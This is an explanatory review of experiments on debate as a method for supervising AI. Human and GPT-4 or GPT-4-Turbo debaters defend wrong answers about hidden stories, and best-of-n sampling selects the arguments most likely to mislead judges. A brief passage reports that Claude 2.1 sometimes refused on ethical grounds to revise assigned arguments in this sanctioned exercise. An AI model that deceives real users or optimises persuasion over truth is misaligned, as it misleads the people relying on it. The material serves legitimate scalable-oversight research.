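# Human and Language-Model Dishonest Debaters on Hidden-Passage Reading Comprehension

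## The hidden-passage debate task and its move from human to model debaters

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who could not have answered it alone decides between them. The proposal rests on the assumption that it is easier to refute a lie than to tell one that an informed opponent can't refute. If that is right, a judge can get true answers from debaters who know more than the judge does.

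To test the assumption, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. In one family of experiments, both debaters read a story that the judge never reads. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran the task mainly with human debaters, most of them from a university debate team. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as both debaters, and made them more persuasive by sampling several arguments and keeping the best one. In both versions, one debater, the liar, has to defend the wrong answer as a proxy for a future AI system that argues for something false.

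### The stories and the questions

The questions come from *QuALITY*, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test whether language models can understand long texts. They hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read whole articles and write ten questions on each, with four answer options per question. The articles average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Most are science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an archive of public-domain books, and the debate experiments use only those.

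Two groups of annotators then answered every question. Five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to pick an option. Another three or five people read the whole text with no time limit. When most of the timed group got a question wrong and the untimed group got it right, the question went into the hard subset, which has 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. On a sample of the hard questions, the majority vote of new readers with the full text was right 89.1% of the time.

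The untimed readers also rated how much of the text each question required and named the best "distractor", the most tempting wrong answer among the options they had rejected. Both debate experiments kept only two of the four options, the correct answer and the best distractor. Readers agreed much less about the distractor than about the answer. Their median Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.21 for the distractor and 0.71 for the answer. The dishonest debater therefore usually has a tempting answer to defend, though not always the most tempting of the three wrong ones.

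A dishonest debater can support a wrong answer with a real quote from the story. One question about "The Cool War" asks why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sells small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted them as a scapegoat for his own plans, and the distractor is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. In a transcript that Michael and colleagues discuss, the dishonest debater quotes Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The line fits the distractor well, and at that point the judge gave the correct answer only a 30% chance. The honest debater then quoted later passages in which Pashkov, having stolen an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car. The judge ended at 99% for the correct answer.

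Anyone with the story could have read on and found the invoice, but the judge had to wait for a debater to produce it. The experiments depend on this expertise gap. General knowledge hardly helps the judge close it, because the plots are invented. In 91% of the 2023 debates, judges started within five points of 50–50. When Khan and colleagues showed some judges only the question and the two answers in 2024, people chose correctly 60% of the time and language models 48%, so the wording of the answers may help human judges slightly. The debaters' advantage is limited to knowing more about one text, since the design doesn't make them better at reasoning than the judge.

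Khan and colleagues also stayed with QuALITY, and recommend it, partly because models are able to lie on it. On general-knowledge and mathematics questions, a model that has to defend a wrong answer often concedes or admits to the error it has slipped in. They call this self-defeating behaviour and attribute it to training that favours honesty. It was rarer on QuALITY, because a long story offers quotable lines for either side and a good distractor already has some support in the text. Deception rates from this task therefore describe lies that the text makes easy to support, and may not generalise well to a model asked to defend a false proof.

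### Debate, consultancy and verified quotes

In a debate session, two debaters who have the story argue for different answers, one correct and one wrong, and the judge picks one. In consultancy, the baseline, a single consultant who has the story argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge knows those odds and can question the consultant, but nobody else is there to contradict the consultant's claims. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, this method trains the model to sound right. A consultant can write twice as much as a single debater, so the judge sees about the same amount of text per round in both formats.

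"Honest" and "dishonest" refer only to the answer a debater is assigned. The debater with the correct answer is called honest and the one with the wrong answer dishonest, whatever that person or model believes or says. Michael and colleagues record one honest debater who lied on purpose because it seemed the better tactic. In feedback forms after the 2023 sessions, debaters rated the official answer as a toss-up 10% of the time and as more likely wrong than right about 3% of the time, so a few of the dishonest debaters may have had the better reading of the story.

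Liars are best compared by their deception rate, which is the share of sessions containing a liar in which the judge chooses the wrong answer. Every debate contains a liar, so the deception rate for debate is 100% minus the judge's accuracy. Only half of all consultancies contain one, so their results have to be split by whether the consultant was assigned the correct answer. An overall accuracy of 75% could mean that judges believe every honest consultant and half of the dishonest ones, or that they are wrong a quarter of the time with both.

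Without a check on evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot and the judge could not tell. Both experiments therefore use verified quotes, which are passages that software has confirmed appear word for word in the story. The 2023 platform highlighted them in yellow and listed them beside the transcript in story order. In 2024, the model debaters placed their quotes between tags. A program then checked whether each quote exactly matched text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked it as verified or unverified. It did not mark quotations outside the tags. The judge was instructed to trust only verified quotes.

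Khan and colleagues measured how much the quotes contribute, using GPT-4-Turbo (an OpenAI model of late 2023) as both debater and judge. In both debate and consultancy, the judge's accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote. When they could quote but not argue, accuracy rose above its level in the normal format. The liar therefore benefits from free text. The software checks only the wording of quotes, so a debater can still present Pashkov's remark about the United States as his whole motive.

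### From written arguments to live debaters

The first two studies of debate with QuALITY did not hide the story completely, and neither found a benefit from debate. In the earlier one, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to argue for correct and wrong options. Each argument ran to at most 500 characters and came with one to three snippets from the story, and writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked the option they had defended. The judges were 194 crowd workers who had 90 seconds with the full text. They alternated between seeing the text alone, the text with snippets, and the text with both snippets and arguments, and no worker judged the same question in more than one condition. Workers did worst with the text alone and best with the text and snippets. Adding arguments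 to the snippets did not help, and a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

One possible reason was that the two arguments in a pair never answered each other. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, used the better half of a pool of 32 judges, and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. Judges could also abstain. When they had only a weak incentive to do so, they were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with them, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Their share of wrong answers rose from about 17% without arguments to about 20% with them. None of these differences was statistically significant. Writers earned more for persuading a judge of the wrong answer than of the right one, but two annotators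 who graded a sample of the texts still rated those on the correct side higher.

Michael and colleagues suspected that the brief look at the story had undermined the test, because a judge who can skim the text may learn more from it than from the debaters and stop paying attention to them. They removed the judge's access to the story, let the judge question the debaters, and let the session run as long as the judge wanted, so a debater had to keep defending a claim until the judge no longer doubted it. Under these rules, judges reached the correct answer in 84% of debates between people, compared with 74% of consultancies with people. Because these rules all changed at once, comparing the results with those from 2022 cannot show which change made the difference, and the absolute accuracies are not comparable either.

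Human debaters are slow and expensive, and researchers can't set how skilled they are. The 2023 study took nearly a year from the first pilots to final results and produced 413 sessions. With models, Khan and colleagues could set the level of skill, match a debater against a copy of itself, and run hundreds of questions. Both copies got nearly the same prompt, which named the answer to defend but didn't say whether it was correct. The prompt left this out because telling a model that its answer is wrong makes it more likely to give up, and because any difference between the prompts could leak to the judge. The dishonest model, like the dishonest human, therefore has to work out from the story that its answer is wrong.

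The two protocols share the task and differ in most of the details.

| | Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Khan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | People, with GPT-4 in separate sessions | Language models only |
| Debater's turn | Up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotes | Up to 150 words (target 100, minimum 70) |
| Consultant's turn | Up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 of quotes | Up to 300 words |
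| Order of speaking | Simultaneous opening statements, then debater A before debater B | Simultaneous in every round |
| End of the session | The judge decides, and pays a small penalty for each continuation | Always after three rounds |
| Judge's part | Comments, questions and a probability in every round | Static version: reads a finished transcript. Interactive version: can comment between rounds |
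| Human judges | 19 participants who both debated and judged | 21 hired judges, the remainder of 30 after training and a test |
| Feedback to judges | Correct answer after every session, plus group reviews | None after training |
| Question filter | Hard subset; all untimed readers correct; more than a sentence or two of context needed | Similar, and all untimed readers must also call the question answerable and unambiguous |

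The turns are closer in length than they appear, since 750 characters is about 130 English words. In the static version of consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant, and the human judge only read the finished exchange and chose an answer.

### How the 2023 participants scored

Michael and colleagues paid participants by the hour and ranked them on leaderboards by average score. A judge's score for one session was

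S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Suppose a judge continues twice and stops at 90% for the correct answer. The logarithm of 0.9 to base 2 is about −0.15, the two continuations cost 0.10, and the score is about −0.25. If the 90% had been on the wrong answer, p would be 0.1 and the score about −3.42. A judge who declares 50–50 at the outset and stops gets −1. Scores can never rise above zero.

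Under this rule, judges maximize their expected score by reporting their true beliefs. Ignoring the penalty for rounds, a judge who is 70% sure and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3), or about −0.88. Reporting 90% instead lowers it to about −1.10. The expected loss from misreporting equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief and the report, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The length penalty keeps judges from asking for the entire story piece by piece, but it is small enough that, at 90% confidence, another round is worthwhile if the judge expects to gain two percentage points.

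A debater's score was log₂ of the judge's final probability for their answer. There was no deduction for length, since that would have given debaters who expected to lose a reason to argue badly and end the debate sooner. The correct and incorrect sides had separate leaderboards, so dishonest debaters were ranked only against each other.

The logarithmic score can favor cautious lies over bold ones that deceive more judges. A debater whose bold lies leave the judge at 90% for the wrong answer half the time, and at 1% when the honest debater exposes them the other half, averages about −3.40. A debater whose cautious lies always leave the judge at 20% averages −2.32 and ranks higher, despite never winning. The scoring rule may therefore have lowered the human deception rate, to the extent that the students played for the leaderboard. They may equally have cared about winning outright, as competitive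 debaters tend to.

The models in 2024 faced no such penalty for losing badly. Khan and colleagues measured a debater's persuasiveness by how often the judge chose its answer, so a narrow loss counted the same as a heavy one. They averaged this rate over debates where the debater was assigned the correct answer and debates where it was assigned a wrong one, so the measure needs no answer key.

### What could change a liar's chances

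Several of the differences in the table affect how often a liar succeeds, though not all in the same direction. The largest is probably the judges' experience. The 2023 judges had played the liar in other sessions, learned the truth after each judgement, and attended regular meetings to review sessions that had gone wrong. The 2024 judges answered their 47 test questions over four weeks without being told whether they were right, because Khan and colleagues wanted to limit learning effects. Human liars in 2023 therefore faced better-trained judges, but the liars attended the same meetings and learned from them too.

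Debaters in 2023 did not know which round would be the last, so any lie risked a reply unless the judge stopped too soon, which sometimes happened. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three, partly to prevent such early stops, so a debater could attack in the second round and defend in the third. But claims made in the third round go unanswered. This helps a dishonest debater more than an honest one, whom the text supports in every round.

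Speaking order affects how far a dishonest debater can tailor a lie to the opponent's argument. In their pilots, Michael and colleagues chose simultaneous openings in part so that a dishonest debater speaking second could not build a story around the honest debater's speech. After the openings, though, debater B always saw A's latest speech before responding and spoke last before the judge decided. Seats were random, so the effect of speaking order evens out over many sessions. The 2024 models saw an opponent's argument only in the next round. Dishonest human debaters also tended to take longer over their speeches, so the 2023 platform held back each speech until both were in to avoid revealing which debater was lying.

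A liar in a static debate doesn't have to answer questions from the judge. In a static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo asks the questions, so the pressure on a liar depends on how good they are. Every liar in 2023 had to answer a person, who could ask for the lines just before and after a quote. The stricter question filter of 2024 should also make lying harder, since it removes some of the ambiguous questions on which a wrong answer is partly defensible.

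The rules differ in so many ways that comparing a human deception rate from 2023 with a model's from 2024 would mix the effect of the liar with the effect of the rules. Michael and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a debater and consultant on their own platform, with the same pool of judges, so most of the rules stay fixed in that comparison while the liar changes.

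## Human and GPT-4 liars under one protocol: the 2023 experiment

Language models could barely do the task when the 2023 study began. Samuel Bowman, a co-author, said in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that the team started with human debaters because models weren't yet reliable enough to be interesting. In July 2023, Michael and colleagues added GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to the same platform. GPT-4 argued both sides in the AI debates and was the only expert in the AI consultancies. Humans judged all four conditions.

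| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Deception rate | 16% | 40% | 22% | 13% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quoted characters per round (limit 500) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Share of quoted text that repeats earlier quotes | 3% | 2% | 35% | 26% |
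| Information gained per round (bits) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

GPT-4 deceived judges slightly more often than people did in debate, and much less often in consultancy. The debate figures are a poor measure of skill at lying because GPT-4 also replaced the honest human debater, and a weak lie can succeed if the opponent fails to expose it. A consultant has no opponent, so the consultancy figures come closer to measuring the liar's skill alone.

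### Deception rates in consultancy

Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. Overall accuracy in human consultancy was 74%, and about half the consultants were honest, so judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. With GPT-4 the pattern was reversed, and judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the correct one.

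Dishonest consultants misled judges only 40% of the time, even though they were the judge's only source of information. They could not force the judge to guess, and so be wrong half the time, by refusing to answer questions. The judge could see which answer the consultant was defending, so a refusal would have given the liar away. Dishonest consultants therefore had to cooperate, and each answer gave the judge something to probe. Judges still found human consultancies considerably harder than human debates, because they could not tell whether the consultant was lying outright or hiding a relevant passage.

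Michael and colleagues report percentages for these subgroups but not counts. Only one split of the 76 GPT-4 consultancies fits all the rounded percentages, with judges right in 28 of 38 honest sessions and 33 of 38 dishonest ones. GPT-4 therefore deceived judges in 5 of 38 dishonest sessions. Several splits fit the 96 human consultancies, but honesty was assigned by coin flip, and assuming an even split gives 19 deceptions in 48 dishonest sessions.

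By Wilson's method, which suits small samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 54% for the human deception rate and from about 6% to 27% for GPT-4's. The difference is 26 percentage points, with an interval from about 7 to 42, and a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.01. We can therefore be fairly confident that human consultants deceived these judges more often than GPT-4 did, though the size of the gap is uncertain. These calculations treat the sessions as independent, but the same few people judged and consulted repeatedly, so the true uncertainty is larger.

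The evidence for the reversal within GPT-4's own sessions is much weaker. Judges made 5 errors in 38 sessions when GPT-4 was dishonest and 10 in 38 when it was honest. The p-value for that difference is between 0.15 and 0.25, depending on the test, so judges may not have been any better at finding the truth when GPT-4 was lying. In debate, the difference between GPT-4's 22% and the human 16% could also easily be due to chance.

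### Why an honest GPT-4 did worse

Michael and colleagues suggest that a dishonest GPT-4 often gave itself away. The judge might catch it in a clumsy lie or get it to argue well for the other answer, and either would be a strong sign that its assigned answer was wrong. An honest GPT-4 could not give an equally strong sign of honesty, because a judge who found no lie might have missed one.

This explains why judges would be less confident about an honest consultant, but not why they would choose the wrong answer. Suppose that questioning exposes a dishonest GPT-4 in 70% of sessions and never makes an honest one look dishonest. If honest and dishonest sessions are equally common, a consultant who isn't exposed has a 100/130, or 77%, chance of being honest. The judge should still choose that consultant's answer, and would then be right in every honest session. Real judges were wrong in about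 a quarter of honest sessions, so an honest GPT-4 must sometimes have looked dishonest.

The judges' choices support the same conclusion. Judges chose the consultant's answer in 33 of the 76 sessions with GPT-4 (43%) and in about 64% of those with human consultants, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.01). They believed GPT-4 less often whether it was honest or not, so they accepted fewer of its lies but also rejected more of its correct answers.

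GPT-4's deception rate of 13% therefore reflects both how little judges believed it in general and how badly it lied. Comparing how often judges accepted correct and wrong answers from the same kind of consultant can separate the two. Judges accepted 74% of GPT-4's correct answers and 13% of its wrong ones, a gap of 61 points. For people, the gap was about 48 points (88% and 40%). GPT-4's lies may have been easier to tell from its honest arguments than people's lies were from theirs, but with these samples the 13-point difference between the gaps could be chance.

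### How GPT-4 argued

GPT-4 gave judges less than half as much new evidence per round as people did. In consultancy, it quoted 169 new characters per round, against 402 for people. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text had already appeared, even though its prompt included two instructions not to reuse quotes. In feedback sessions, judges often said it was difficult to get more new quotes from it.

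Judges also rated the debaters on scales from 1 to 5 after each session. GPT-4 averaged 1.6 for how well it answered its opponent's arguments, and people averaged 2.5. For the quality of their evidence, the averages were 2.2 and 2.5. Both differences are statistically significant, but the first is much larger. Judges gave these ratings after learning the correct answer, which may have affected their scores.

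The ratings and quote counts show that GPT-4 argued poorly in general, which would explain why judges often disbelieved it when it was right. Because these measures don't separate honest sessions from dishonest ones, they can't show that it argued worse when it had to lie. The evidence for that is in the judges' decisions.

Human consultants quoted more than human debaters, although they had no opponent to contradict them. Michael and colleagues suspect that consultants have to rely on evidence because a judge has little reason to trust a lone consultant's claims. In debate, even a claim without a quote gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it. A high rate of quotation is therefore not a sign of honesty, since a dishonest consultant can quote much of the story and leave out the passage that matters.

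Michael and colleagues measured how much judges learned as the base-2 logarithm of the final probability for the correct answer divided by the initial one. A judge who goes from 50% to 100% for the correct answer gains one bit. On average, judges gained 0.09 bits per round in human debates and almost nothing in the other three conditions. Confident mistakes lower the average sharply, so it can be near zero even with the 80% accuracy seen in GPT-4 consultancy. For example, a judge who starts at 50% and finishes at 97% gains 0.96 bits when right and loses 4.06 when wrong. If that judge is right 80% of the time, the average gain is slightly below zero.

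In all four conditions, judges who reported 90% confidence or more were overconfident. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. Below 90%, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies, so a lone human liar could leave them too confident. In every condition except human debate, the average judge would have scored better by declaring 50–50 and stopping at once, for a score of −1.

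### How strong the result for debate is

When the debaters and consultants were human, judges were right 10 percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy. Michael and colleagues report p = 0.04 for this difference. The 95% interval runs from about zero to 21 points, and if judges had got one more of the 154 debates wrong, p would have risen to about 0.06.

The sessions weren't a clean random sample, since the judges differed between conditions and some questions came up more than once. To account for the judges, Michael and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects logistic model, in which the probability that judge j is right in condition s is

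P(correct) = σ(β₀ + βₛ + uⱼ + uₛⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. β₀ is the baseline for human debate, and βₛ is the change from that baseline in condition s. The two u terms represent the judge's general skill and any extra skill in that condition. The estimated β₀ was 1.8, which corresponds to 86% accuracy for an average judge. For human consultancy, βₛ was −0.7, which lowers accuracy to 75%. That change was barely significant (p = 0.0487). Neither GPT-4 condition differed significantly from human debate.

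Judges' skill varied far more in GPT-4 consultancy than in any other condition. The estimated variance of their condition-specific skill was 2.8, compared with 0.3 in human consultancy. With GPT-4 consultants, a judge of average general skill would be about 97% accurate if their condition-specific skill were one standard deviation above the mean, and about 53% accurate if it were one below. The variance estimate is rough because it comes from only 76 sessions, but it suggests that some judges were very good at questioning GPT-4 while others did little better than guess. The 13% deception rate may therefore depend heavily on who was judging.

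Michael and colleagues also checked whether a few easy or hard stories could account for the results. If so, correctness would vary less among judgements about the same story than across the whole condition, but it hardly ever did.

After publication, one critic objected that only one comparison among the four conditions was significant, with a p-value of 0.04, and asked whether the team had corrected for multiple tests. Four conditions allow six pairwise comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value below about 0.008. Michael confirmed that the team had made no correction, but replied that the comparison between human debate and human consultancy was the study's primary endpoint and that the team had expected a clear difference there beforehand. That is a reasonable defence, though the team developed the consultancy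 baseline only in June 2023, four months after it began collecting debates.

Michael also argued that we should expect an experiment like this to find a small effect. The debaters' only extra knowledge is a story that takes about half an hour to read, and he expects debate to help more as the gap in knowledge between debaters and judge widens. Consultancy is also a strong baseline when the judge is skilled and persistent, because the judge can keep questioning the consultant until satisfied. Each human debate took around two hours of people's time in total, so the sample was bound to be small.

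For the same reason, Michael recommends reading the result as a trade-off between accuracy and effort, which is why judges lost points for each extra round. Human debates were 68% as long as human consultancies and used 61% as much quoted evidence. But debates were 1.3 rounds shorter on average, so the penalty accounts for only about 0.07 of the 0.35-point difference in judges' average scores. The rest comes from the probabilities that judges gave at the end.

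The authors differ somewhat on how much better debate could become. The two best judges, who both co-authored the study, were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. One of them took this as a sign that more careful judging could raise accuracy to at least 90%. The other judges' accuracy was about 80%. Bowman was more cautious in his talk. He said that after the students had practised for several hours a week over several months, judges were still confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions, and that he saw no easy way to make the method really robust.

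### What else differed between people and GPT-4

Human debates ran from February to August 2023, but the consultancies did not begin until June and the GPT-4 sessions until July. Participants also came and went as their availability changed. By the time regular feedback sessions started, judges were experienced with human debates but still learning how to handle consultants and GPT-4. This may have made debate look better than consultancy. But judges in the later sessions also had more general practice. The mixed-effects model adjusts for who the judge was, but not for the judge's experience at the time or for who the consultant was.

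Timing matters less for the comparison between human and GPT-4 consultants, because both sets of sessions took place in the same summer. The consultants differed much more in preparation. The human liars had been practising for months and learning from feedback, while GPT-4 learned nothing from one session to the next. Six of the 19 human participants also belonged to the research team.

Michael and colleagues gave GPT-4 a single prompt for each format, containing the rules, instructions to convince the judge and never concede its answer, and two complete examples from earlier human sessions with their stories. Stories average about 6,300 tokens, so GPT-4 had to find its evidence in roughly 19,000 tokens of fiction, only a third of which came from the story the question was about. This may have contributed to its trouble with new quotes, although they didn't test that. They did not optimise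 the prompt heavily, and they acknowledge that a better one might have elicited more skilful deception and argument.

The prompt also gave GPT-4 mixed instructions when it had to lie. It required GPT-4 to support every claim with evidence and logical reasoning, and did not give it explicit permission to hide or distort evidence. The human participants understood that the game required one side to deceive. A model that followed its instructions closely could have taken them as a reason to present the evidence fairly, even when the evidence favoured the other answer.

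The GPT-4 conditions used only one model and one prompt, so it is also hard to generalise from their finding that debate gave no benefit. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate beat consultancy by 4–10% when human judges assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change with the help of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. This was not a direct retest, because those judges had their own opinions and there was no hidden story. Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in most of their conditions on two other datasets.

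Training is the hardest confound to remove. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, and Michael and colleagues accept that this may partly explain why it was a weak dishonest consultant. If so, the low deception rate reflects what GPT-4 tended to do under this prompt, and a model with the same abilities but different training might lie much better. The experiment can't separate the effect of training from a lack of ability, because it had no version of GPT-4 without the honesty training.

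*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a later project at New York University that ran into the same difficulty with stronger models. People with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, while language models argued for the correct or the incorrect one. After two pilots the researchers dropped the project in that form, chiefly because they could not get GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to argue competently for wrong answers on easy questions. This failure makes it less likely that GPT-4's trouble with lying in 2023 came only from a weak model or a poor prompt. It doesn't prove that honesty training was to blame, because code offers less room for a plausible misreading than a story does.

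## Selecting the most persuasive arguments: the best-of-n experiment

In 2023, GPT-4 had one prompt and one attempt at each speech, and it lied unconvincingly. A model can often do better without further training if it writes several drafts and only the strongest is used. This is best-of-n sampling, where n is the number of drafts. Khan and colleagues applied it to both the honest and the dishonest debater, then measured whether judges became more or less accurate. For this part of the study, they used language models as judges, which let them compare twenty debaters on hundreds of questions. They tested human judges separately.

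### How best-of-n picks an argument

In each round, every debater's argument went through five steps:

1. The debater model writes n candidate arguments from the same prompt.
2. The quote-checking program marks each quote in each candidate as verified or unverified.
3. Each candidate goes into its own copy of the transcript, next to a dummy reply from the opponent: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
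4. A preference model, which cannot see the story, reads each copy and names the answer that is more likely to be correct, A or B. The candidate's score is the log probability that the preference model gives to the letter of the debater's assigned answer.
5. The candidate with the highest score enters the debate, and the others are thrown away.

The dummy reply stands in for the opponent's argument for that round, which doesn't exist yet because the two debaters write at the same time. In the main experiments, the preference model was GPT-4-Turbo with nearly the same instructions as the judge, so an argument counts as persuasive if it leads a judge-like model to favor the assigned answer. The procedure is the same whichever answer is correct. For a dishonest debater, it therefore selects the argument that makes the preference model favor the wrong answer most strongly.

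Khan and colleagues give an example from a story whose narrator, Corrigan, suspects a man named Gorb of posing as an alien to get a job. The debater has to argue that Corrigan doesn't regard Gorb as a hero. In one candidate argument, which scores −0.00015, the debater quotes Corrigan's refusal to be "bilked" and his curt goodbye. In another, which scores −0.0476, the debater quotes him calling the act a clever switch that he could "appreciate" intellectually. The scores are natural logarithms of the probability the preference model gave the assigned answer, which was 99.98% after the first candidate and 95.4% after the second. The first candidate goes into the debate. The second may have scored lower because its quote shows a little admiration for Gorb, which helps the other side.

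Language-model judges also favour long arguments. When Khan and colleagues ran a small tournament between debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words, their ratings rose with length. To keep best-of-n from simply selecting the longest draft, Khan and colleagues generated three drafts for every candidate they needed (48 for best-of-16) and rejected those that broke the word limits. If too few were left, they filled the gaps with rejected drafts, shortening any that were too long.

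### Why critiques helped less

In critique-and-refinement, the other method tested, the debater revises its argument instead of choosing between drafts. A critic model with access to the story writes several critiques of the argument. A preference model picks the critique that would most help the debater defend its assigned answer, and the debater uses it to rewrite the argument. The two methods can be combined by sampling several first drafts and several rewrites and keeping the best each time.

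Best-of-n made debaters more persuasive than critiques did. With GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge, a debater with 16 critiques to choose from beat a debater with a single unrevised draft only 50.4% of the time, and it lost to best-of-4 in 56.6% of debates. Best-of-4 combined with eight critiques also ranked below best-of-16 when GPT-4-Turbo judged, although both methods need 16 model calls.

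Khan and colleagues conclude that it is harder for a model to write a useful critique than to recognise a good argument. Some of the problems were specific to lying. When a critic demanded evidence that the story doesn't contain, a debater with the wrong answer conceded more often. Dishonest debaters were also more likely to mention the critique in their arguments. The researchers had to reject those drafts because they would have confused the judge. Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise an argument.

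Critiques might also do worse for a more mechanical reason. Best-of-n scores the arguments themselves with a model that closely resembles the judge, whereas critique-and-refinement on its own scores only the advice, and the debater may not follow good advice well.

### Win rates and Elo ratings

To compare debaters, Khan and colleagues start from the win rate. When debaters D₁ and D₂ argue over N questions, the win rate of D₁ is

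ω₁ = (1/N) × (number of questions on which the judge picks D₁'s answer)

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the debaters then swap answers and argue every question again. The average of the two win rates, ω̄₁, measures persuasiveness. If h is the share of debates that D₁ wins with the correct answer and d is its deception rate with the wrong one, then

ω̄₁ = (h + d)/2

A debater can thus become more persuasive by being better at telling the truth, better at lying, or both. The formula also explains why many of the win rates below are close to 50%. If the correct answer to a question wins no matter which debater defends it, each debater wins once and loses once on that question.

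An Elo rating, a measure first used for chess players, combines results against different opponents into one number. Two debaters with ratings E₁ and E₂ have the predicted win rate

ω̄₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The fitting procedure chooses ratings that minimize the squared differences between predicted and observed win rates. Only differences between ratings matter, so Khan and colleagues set single-draft Claude 2.1 to zero. Across their three language-model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141. Its predicted win rate against single-draft Claude 2.1 is therefore 1/(1 + 10^(−141/400)), or about 69%. The ratings are meant for predictions like this one, since the two debaters never met in the tournament.

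An overall rating can't show whether a debater owes its wins to honest or to dishonest debates. Each debater therefore also gets a rating for correct assignments, Eᶜ, and one for wrong assignments, Eᴵ. When D₁ has the correct answer and D₂ the wrong one, the predicted win rate of D₁ is

ω_C = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ᴵ − E₁ᶜ)/400))

A debater's correct-side advantage is Eᶜ − Eᴵ. In self-play, where a model debates a copy of itself, the honest copy's win rate equals the judge's accuracy. An advantage of zero therefore predicts 50% accuracy, 100 predicts 64%, and 200 predicts 76%.

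Later work has adopted these measures. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses the same averaged win rate and self-play accuracy on QuALITY. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) splits ratings by whether a model argues for what it believes.

### The tournament

The twenty debaters were versions of GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo with different numbers of drafts and critiques, plus the older Claude 1.3 with a single draft. Khan and colleagues used a Swiss format, in which each debater meets opponents with a similar record and never the same one twice, instead of playing the 190 matches needed to pair every debater with every other. They planned five rounds but stopped after four, with 40 matches played, because the ratings looked representative and another round would have cost too much.

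Each match covered 291 questions, and each debater defended both answers to every question in separate debates. GPT-4-Turbo judged every debate twice, with the debaters' positions swapped, because language-model judges tend to favour one position. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo later judged the same transcripts. The table covers some of the matches and gives the average win rate of the debater named first.

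| Match | GPT-4-Turbo judging | Claude 2.1 judging | GPT-3.5-Turbo judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo: best-of-16 against single draft | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| Claude 2.1: best-of-4 against single draft | 59.9% | 58.5% | 54.9% |
| Claude 2.1: best-of-16 against best-of-4 | 55.6% | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| Claude 2.1: best-of-4 against 16 critiques | 57.0% | 54.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo: best-of-16 against best-of-4 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 53.4% |
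| GPT-4-Turbo: best-of-16 against best-of-8 | 50.4% | 50.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo: best-of-16 against best-of-32 | 50.5% | 50.9% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo: 16 critiques against single draft | 50.4% | 50.6% | 54.1% |
| Single drafts: GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 2.1 | 58.2% | 60.7% | 57.8% |

With 582 debates per match, a win rate within about four points of 50% could be due to chance. Best-of-n clearly helped the two weaker models. GPT-4-Turbo gained less from extra drafts, perhaps because its first draft was already good.

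Models earned higher ratings when arguing for correct answers than for wrong ones, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge's accuracy rose with the debater's overall rating. When both debaters were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, the judge was right 76% of the time, so the dishonest copy deceived it in 24% of debates. The same judge was right 48% of the time without a debate and 92.5% of the time when it could read the story.

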